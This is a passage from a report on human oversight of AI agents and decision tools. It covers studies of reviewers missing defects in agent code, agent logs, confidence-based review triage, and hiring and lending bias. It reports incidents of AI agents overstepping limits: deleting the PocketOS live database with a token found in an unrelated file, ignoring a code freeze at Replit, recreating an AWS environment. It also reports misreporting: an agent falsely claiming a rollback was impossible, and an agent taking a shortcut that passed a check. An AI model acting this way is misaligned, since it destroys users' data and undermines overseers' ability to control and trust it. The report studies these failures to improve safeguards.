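Participants could not rely on their own confidence to tell whether they had missed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Feedback lowered average confidence on these tasks only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks, but comparing different people's ratings revealed little. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

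Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is the time spent on the repair, so requiring every review to last ten minutes might not help. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing, 62% against 43%. They may have been reading or thinking, but software that tracks keyboard activity would record this as idle time.

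Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest that fluency with AI tools is a poor basis for choosing reviewers. People who delegate to agents every day may have had much more practice requesting code than judging it.

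Participants seemed to pay closer attention briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The researchers suggest that a single success may restore trust and reduce scrutiny, and they describe the evidence as suggestive. It is thin because the 11 tasks came from just six people, and the true fix rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Fading attention alone is also unlikely to explain the low figure. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed about 40%, so a return to normal attention should have produced a rate closer to 40% than to 9%.

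The tasks varied so much in difficulty that the overall rate, 28 of 71 or 39%, depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Real projects are also larger than a single function, and real developers have more to lose. A company therefore can't use this rate to predict what share of defects its own reviewers will miss.

### A correct result from the wrong method

Sometimes an agent's output is correct but its work is still unacceptable. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, carry out ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's standards call for calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across flies.

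The agent instead picked a single fly for which there was a lot of data and used it to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the team's tolerance and the task counted as passed. The researchers discovered the substitution only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong result. Comparing only the final number with a known answer therefore can't show whether the method was sound.

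Another task involved labelling the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. To check such an analysis, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes far less time than reading the code, and it draws on what a biologist knows about flies.

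But the plot might not reveal another error he described. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. Comparing the labels with a few frames labelled by hand, at the instant when a leg lifts off, would be a better test for this error. The reviewer therefore needs to know which errors are likely, because a quick visual check and a precise test catch different ones.

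The laboratory also debated how much of the method to include in its requests. Detailed instructions could tell the agent to calculate an average for each fly, but someone has to think of every detail, and a request that contains the whole method leaves the agent little to work out. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but the detailed version cost more to run. Passi and Singh's account shows how plausible results can conceal a faulty method, but it comes mainly from one laboratory and includes no miss rates, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

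### Reading the agent's record

A reviewer can check the agent's method by reading its log, but logs are long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to arrive at two city names. Reading the messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

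Logs can contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One remedy the paper considers is a separate judge, human or automatic, that reads this unused evidence. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and the sample included only failures. Successful runs may also contain messages that seem to contradict the result, so it is unclear from this study how many false alarms such a judge would raise.

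Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make the record easier for people to use. They tested an agent that works in a web browser rather than a coding agent, but its users also have to check a long chain of steps. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the standard display, which lists the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

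The second study compared three new displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The participants' reasons are more informative, as those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Developers make the same inference when they treat a good plan as proof of good work, but an agent can carry out a sensible step badly.

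For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log, and linked each item to the evidence for it. Every participant judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
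| Average time to identify an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts derived from the published percentages and averages show that participants missed 11 of 24 errors with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With so few participants, even the time saving is uncertain, because its statistical range includes no effect.

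The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, and the display's design may partly explain it. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. A display that ran its own test of each requirement might help people catch more errors, but the researchers did not try one. Some participants also repeated the task in their own browser, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

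### How much work needs a reviewer

Anthropic puts the average time users spend with Claude Code at 20 hours a week. This figure doesn't separate supervision from other uses of the tool and excludes review done elsewhere, so it can't be used to estimate the time spent on oversight.

An organisation can reduce the cost of review by checking only some of the work, if it can tell which work needs checking. This is why two systems with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the AI evaluation company Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each system had to give a verdict and state how confident it was. Verdicts above a chosen confidence level stood without review, and the rest would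 go to a clinician.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is the average of two success rates, one for the verdicts that nobody reviews and one for those that a clinician handles, each weighted by its share of the cases. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the confidence level for each system and the other half to test whether the arrangement met a target of 76%. The accuracy of unreviewed verdicts in this table follows from their other figures:

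| | Anthropic's Sonnet 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no human review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of verdicts that skip review | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Estimated reliability of the whole arrangement | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest clinician success rate that still meets the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5's verdicts needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which ones were wrong. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. For every 1,000 cases, clinicians would review 96 more with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5, which adds 16 hours of work at ten minutes per case.

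Both arrangements ended up well above 76% because the researchers built in a safety margin and required statistical confidence that the target had been met. The available confidence levels also affect the result. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to correctness. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the nearest usable cut-off for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required. A single review percentage is therefore a poor basis for choosing a system. Higher targets also require more human review. At an 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

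These results come from medical records, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for code. The method carries over more easily, but so does its main weakness, which is that errors made with high confidence go unreviewed. A silent defect in code may well be one of these errors, since the agent has seen its own tests pass.

The calculation also assumes that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects. If reviewers corrected the same share of the agent's wrong verdicts without spoiling any correct ones, and the agent was already right in 60% of the cases it passed on, about 76% of the reviewed cases would end up right. GPT-5.4 would then miss the target, because its arrangement needs a success rate of at least 80.5%. A team deciding how much of its agents' code to review would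 first have to measure how many seeded errors its reviewers catch.

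## When agents delete data or cause outages

Once an agent has deleted data, a reviewer can no longer reject the action as they could reject bad code. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

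### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers can test changes without affecting customers. By his account, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. A volume is the unit in which PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, stores an application's data.

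The agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions, including in the live system. The agent used it and, within nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. An explanation that an agent gives afterwards is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the action. This one is at least plausible, because *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in the test and live systems.

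On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday.

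Railway gave its own version the following week, in a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and in a statement from its chief executive, Jake Cooper. The two companies agree on what the agent did but differ on the safeguards:

| | Crane, on April 25 | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | Every token has full power | Narrower tokens existed, but the choice wasn't obvious |
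| Undoing a deletion | Impossible | Possible for 48 hours from the dashboard, but not by the older route the agent used |
| Backups | Lost with the volume | Off-site copies existed, and the other backups only looked unavailable |
| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Complete 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane made contact |

Crane later confirmed the 30 minutes and praised Cooper for acting fast. But Crane's original post says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and it quotes a reply, so the first day remains unexplained.

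Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no answer. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), also said it had seen no statement from either company. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop actions that would destroy live systems. It is still unknown why they didn't stop this deletion.

### Where a person could have stopped the deletion

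Crane's first opportunity to prevent the deletion came when he created the token, because a token limited to the staging project could not have deleted live data, whatever the agent did. He could have chosen a narrower token, if Railway's account is right, but he didn't know that the choice mattered. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, he had causal power without epistemic access. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token in Railway's interface gave it more access than the work required.

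PocketOS kept its test and live systems in separate Railway environments, which should have provided a second safeguard. But a token valid for the whole account gives access to both, so the separation depended on the agent correctly identifying which one it was in. A stricter setup gives an agent working in the test environment no credentials for the live system and keeps those credentials out of any file the agent can read.

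A confirmation request would have been the last chance to prevent the deletion, but the route the agent used didn't have one. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Typing "DELETE" into a box wouldn't be enough, since an agent can do that as easily as a person can. Crane might still have approved the deletion, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, but he would have had far more reason than they did to read a rare message about his own database. The message would also have to state that the volume held live customer data, since its name was the same in both systems.

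People also delete the wrong data through their own mistakes. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong one of two volumes on April 13, by the same route, and losing live data. Someone who has picked the wrong volume may well confirm the deletion when asked. A delay before the deletion becomes permanent is more useful here, because the mistake usually becomes obvious once the data is missing. But a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions by this route were immediate and permanent, as the company's documentation stated. According to Crane, Cooper said after the PocketOS incident that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible."

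Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to this route. Railway (2026) says that an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data in a single step. The delay protects data even if the agent misbehaves and nobody is watching at the time, but somebody still has to notice the loss within two days.

After the deletion, Crane could recover the data only from a backup, but he could not use the backups in the deleted volume that weekend or restore the off-site copies himself. A customer who wants to recover without waiting for the hosting company needs a copy that the agent cannot access with its credentials, and staff who have practised restoring it. Even then, recovery may be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 a developer's agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups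 saved only part of the data.

### A reviewer who is never asked

Crane was at his computer during the nine seconds. He told Aquino he realised something was wrong when he started getting texts because systems were going down. He was nominally a human on the loop, but he had nothing to act on until the deletion was over.

ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on Crane's walkthrough of the session log, says the agent never asked permission. Attention, expertise and good intentions were therefore irrelevant. A test that seeded errors into the requests Crane reviewed would have missed this weakness, because it would have measured only how he handled the requests he saw. If a reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions they see but half of all dangerous actions never reach them, the organisation catches 45% of the total.

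PocketOS had tried to control the agent with written rules instead. Its project file told the agent never to guess, and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. ServiceNow calls such rules advice rather than enforcement. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the events support it, because the agent could read the rules and still had a working token.

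Written instructions had failed similarly in July 2025. An agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's production database even though he had told it to change nothing because of a code freeze. Vanlightly recounts that the agent then told Lemkin the data was gone forever and a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without risk to the code.

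Both companies therefore changed what an agent could do or undo, not only its instructions. Both owners also received false information about recovery, Lemkin from the agent and Crane from a screen that made backups look unavailable. An overseer who believes such a message may stop trying to recover data that still exists, so instructions for restoring it should come from a source other than the agent.

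### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

Larger organisations often respond to an outage by requiring a second person to approve changes. In March 2026, Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, one of which had stopped customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The note also said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

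Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the damage to its own systems, which let one team's error spread further than it should have.

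Internal documents complicate this denial. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document and that someone had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop, according to a document CNBC obtained. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes this as a temporary programme for about 335 critical systems. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists measures including two-person reviews, mandatory documentation of changes and audits by executives.

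The two versions may be compatible. A rule requiring a second reviewer for every change to a critical system covers all engineers, not just those who use AI, even if AI-assisted changes helped to prompt it. Amazon's denial would then be literally accurate, even though its engineers needed more approvals. But the sign-off rule in the briefing note was narrower and aimed at AI, and it is unclear whether Amazon ever applied it.

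### What sign-off adds and costs

A senior engineer may know that a wiki page is out of date, or that a harmless-looking setting controls the checkout. *Looks Fine to Me* also modestly supports choosing experienced reviewers. Sign-off makes a second person responsible before customers are affected.

Senior review takes a lot of time, however. If 30 engineers each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewers need 75 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs, and the number of changes rises as the tools improve. Reviewers who don't get those extra hours will probably approve changes faster. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked an earlier plan for mandatory peer review at the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), on the grounds that it needed the same people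 Amazon had been laying off. Amazon disputes that the cuts contributed to its outages.

A rule about AI-assisted changes can also miss cases like Amazon's one acknowledged AI-related incident. The engineer had taken advice from an AI tool, which might not have made the change count as AI-assisted. A senior colleague would have seen a human's change and, unless the engineer had written it down, would not have known that the reason for it came from an old wiki page. Mandatory documentation may therefore help more here than the second signature.

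Sign-off on code does nothing when an agent acts directly on a running system. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." A tool that customers use to calculate their costs was down for 13 hours. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Critics saw this as an excuse for the AI, but it is also a good argument for technical limits. If anyone with that role could have caused the outage, narrowing its permissions protects the service from both people and agents.

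A technical limit applies equally to every command and needs nobody's attention once it is in place. But it doesn't prevent harmful changes that fall within an agent's permissions. An agent that may update the checkout page can break the checkout without exceeding its access, and a person or a test has to catch that. Limits also slow down legitimate work, which tempts people to create one powerful token and use it everywhere. Even approvals need technical enforcement. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that the causes Treadwell identified included changes that had bypassed authorisation requirements.

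The sensible order is to restrict access first, then make deletions reversible, and then require human approval for the irreversible or far-reaching actions that remain. PocketOS would have needed very few approvals with this approach, because an agent working on staging has no reason to delete anything in the live system.

### What single incidents can show

Similar reports continued after April. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Such reports don't show how often oversight fails, because nobody has published how many comparable sessions gave agents enough access to do such damage. When a developer refuses a deletion in time, it rarely makes the news, so the reports can't be used to calculate a miss rate either. Many failures also go unpublished. In *Poll*, the programming expert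 Herb Sutter says he regularly hears of agents deleting live data at companies in different industries.

Incident databases inherit these gaps, and sometimes errors too. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes outages at the online shop and AWS to AI-assisted code. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of them, so counting such entries treats a disputed cause as established.

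Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it provided no data for an independent analysis (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). The most useful comparison would be the number of incidents per 1,000 changes with and without AI. If AI tools contributed to 60% of incidents but also to 80% of changes, a change made without them would be more than twice as likely to cause an incident. Even that comparison could mislead if engineers avoided using AI for the riskiest work.

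A single incident can disprove a claim that something can't happen and show which safeguards were missing. The PocketOS incident shows that an agent with a broad token could destroy live data before its overseer knew there was a decision to make. Other companies can check for the same weakness before they have an accident. Staff can try to delete the database in a disposable copy of the live system, using the credentials their agent can reach, then check whether anyone is asked for approval and measure how long it takes to restore the data.

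## Recruiters and bank staff deciding with AI recommendations

A recruiter who rejects the better applicant rarely finds out. Discrimination is even harder to spot, because it shows up across many decisions that can each look reasonable alone. The EU's AI Act nonetheless relies on human overseers to help prevent it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers do help, in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

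The experiment used decision-support software, which recommends a choice and leaves the decision to a person. Its models did not generate text or take actions, so the exact figures don't transfer to generative AI or agents.

### How the researchers built a fair and a discriminatory system

For the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to play applicants, so that the advice would be about real people. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which served as a measure of job performance. To simulate repaying a loan, each also decided how much to return to a lender whose 100 points had grown to 300, and could keep it all.

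The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. They built a "fair" and a "generic" model for hiring, and another pair for lending. All four used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers had first tried to correct the bias with a standard software toolkit, but they couldn't protect both gender and nationality at once, so they removed them from the fair models. This doesn't guarantee fairness, because other characteristics can act as proxies for them.

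Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. Before choosing, everyone stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. Those with an AI then saw its preferences in the same format, and the researchers told them plainly whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers received whatever their borrower paid back.

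### Equal trust in both systems

To measure how far people followed the advice, the researchers compared each choice with the gap between the two applicants' overall grades. Someone who always followed the AI would pick the applicant with the higher grade. Even when the gap was widest, the professionals picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one, and afterwards they rated the two as equally fair.

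A follow rate of 55% is close to the 50% expected by chance. People would produce it if they followed the AI in one case out of ten and ignored it in the other nine, agreeing with it by chance in half of those. People who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who did not, so they did not know how much they relied on it.

This independence cost them money. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a longer report by the same team, compares what the professionals achieved with what they would have achieved by always following the advice:

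| | Actual result | Result if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, generic system: points repaid | 110 | 120 |
| Bankers, fair system: points repaid | 107 | 115 |
| Recruiters, generic system: sums solved | 60 | 65 |
| Recruiters, fair system: sums solved | 60 | 61 |

Professionals without an AI did about as well as those who had one. The researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants, so the estimated potential gains are probably too high for new applicants.

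Although people mostly ignored the advice, it affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the bias against men disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The generic system made professionals less likely to choose Italians. That shift was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone.

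The team's two publications differ on how the generic system affected gender bias. The conference paper reports that it turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The statistical analysis in the longer report shows that discrimination against men fell overall and that male professionals switched to favouring men. Both publications report that the advice moved choices towards men and that human oversight didn't prevent this.

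Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether fair advice could make discrimination more precise, and found no sign that it did. To see how it could, suppose a woman would produce seven units of work and a man six, and the employer picks the man unless the woman is better by at least two. An accurate AI shows a gap of one, so the man gets the job. Without it, the employer might misjudge the gap as three and hire the woman. In the experiment, professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices in all three groups, but about as much without an AI as with one.

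### Accepting bad advice and overriding good advice

Automation bias leads overseers to accept AI advice they should reject. Psychologists call the opposite, a general tendency to override sound advice, algorithm aversion. Gaudeul and colleagues think algorithm aversion describes the professionals they studied better than automation bias does.

Like the approval rate for a coding agent's commands, the follow rate can't reveal either failure. Suppose an AI compares 100 pairs of applicants and recommends the better one in 80. Three recruiters each follow it 80 times and override it 20 times:

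| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Recruiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Good advice overridden | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Bad advice followed | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Bad advice overridden | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Better applicant chosen | 100 | 68 | 60 |

Recruiter A overrides the AI only when it is wrong, B overrides it at random, and C overrides it only when it is right. The AI alone would have chosen the better applicant 80 times, so B and C make the results worse.

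Overrides can also introduce discrimination. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail.

### Company interests and unclear rules

Whether a recommendation is bad depends on the goal. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory system was also the more profitable to follow. The professionals earned money for performance but not for fairness, as they might at work.

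Thirteen of them later gave interviews, and seven also joined group workshops. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One banker asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." In the main survey, 71% of the professionals had said their company had a diversity policy, but most of those interviewed didn't know of any organised way their employer prevented discrimination, especially by AI systems.

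They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations, which the law may not provide. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a system's provider may define fairness with a statistical measure, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and judicial intuition. A recruiter who applies the provider's measure could therefore approve a recommendation that a court would find discriminatory.

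Several interviewees thought they added value by judging applicants case by case and noticing qualities such as motivation. They doubted that the AI could consider how an applicant's characteristics interact. The display had encouraged this doubt by reducing a complex model to a separate plus or minus for each characteristic. Bankers in the workshop said they would trust the AI more if they could see how earlier recommendations had turned out. This is hard to provide because a bank learns only much later whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

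Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that employers tell staff when, why and how to override AI recommendations, and that employers record and review the reasons for overrides. The EU Policy Lab, the Commission team behind the study, adds in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. The proposals are reasonable, but the experiment tested none of them. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, not only for overrides, would avoid making it easier to accept a recommendation than to override it.

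### Résumé screening with biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Washington, found far stronger obedience to AI recommendations. It analysed résumé screening by 528 people in the US, recruited online. Few were likely to be professional recruiters. When asked about their experience of hiring or managing employees, participants most often answered "a small amount".

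In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose both candidates from one group and one from the other.

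The recommendations were simulated. In the "moderate" condition, the researchers copied the rate at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed it. In the "severe" condition, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for eight well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
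|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants had shown no significant racial preference without the AI, but when it was moderately biased, they reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Those who called its recommendations unimportant were only partly protected. Severe bias changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have noticed the bias only when it was a familiar prejudice.

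Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening the résumés. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by up to 13%. The result is tentative because none of the direct comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant.

### Why the two studies differ

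The studies measured obedience differently, but both show how far choices moved when the recommendation was reversed. For the well-paid jobs, choices shifted by about 81 percentage points in the American study (from 90% to 9%) and by roughly 10 in the European one (from 55% to 45%).

The difference in candidates probably explains much of the gap. The American participants compared equally qualified people, so they could use the recommendation as a tiebreaker, and following it seemed to have no downside. The European applicants visibly differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had opinions about all three. Having to state their preferences first may also have made the professionals less open to advice. If so, asking people to form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation makes them less likely to simply follow it, but also leaves more room for their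 own prejudices.

The American participants also had a lot to read under a time limit, and nobody warned them that the AI might be biased. The researchers concealed the study's purpose and said only that it compared human and AI recommendations and looked at efficiency. The Europeans knew what kind of system they had, worked in the relevant professions and earned more for better choices. The two studies differed in too many conditions to show which mattered most. In both, however, the AI's bias still affected the result even though a person made the final decision.

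### Child welfare workers who corrected wrong scores

People can do much better than this. In Allegheny County in the US, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they had a tool that rated the risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how workers reacted to real errors. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

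The workers used the tool, and the share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also used their own judgement. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that had been scored too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that they were right, because more than half of the underrated cases they pursued led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

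The workers caught scores that were too high less reliably than scores that were too low. The tool flagged some cases for mandatory investigation, and dropping one required a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, though some of the latter may have warranted investigation because of what the caller said.

They were unusually well placed to catch the tool's errors. They heard about the case from the caller and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information when the tool had misread it. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that workers hired later may not have the same skill. The recruiters and bankers, by contrast, saw only the few facts the AI had used, so they had no independent evidence to correct it with.

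The kind of error also affects how easily an overseer can detect it. A worker can detect a wrong risk score in a single case because it conflicts with something in the child's file, but detecting a preference for men takes either an explicit warning or a comparison across many applicants, because nothing in one applicant's file conflicts with it. The European professionals received such a warning but did not act on it more often.

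Experience with a system may not be enough either. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The piece proposes randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use, and argues that a system shouldn't go into service if overseers can't prevent its biases.

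### Testing oversight of generative hiring tools

A generative system could be harder to resist than the systems in these experiments, because it can argue fluently for each candidate it prefers. Neither hiring study tested this, and even the American one showed only simulated recommendations. An agent that draws up the shortlist also removes some of the recruiter's choices. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

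The method for measuring how often people follow AI recommendations applies to other workplaces better than the measured rates do. An employer can give the same pair of applications to two groups of recruiters and reverse the AI's recommendation for one group. If 70% choose the first applicant when the AI recommends her and 40% do so when it recommends her rival, the recommendation changes her selection rate by 30 percentage points. Repeating the test with pairs in which one applicant is clearly better shows how often recruiters accept bad advice and how often they override good advice. Changing only the names and other signs of gender or origin then shows which applicants those mistakes harm.

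## Training staff to check AI, and keeping their skills

The call workers in Allegheny County who corrected wrong risk scores had learned to judge such cases before the tool existed. People hired later get practice at judging cases without the tool only if their employer provides it. Employers can also teach AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use an AI system and understand its limits and risks. EU law requires employers to support AI literacy. Medicine is a good place to look for evidence on training and skill loss, because researchers can score a doctor's judgement against a known answer.

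### Trained physicians with wrong advice

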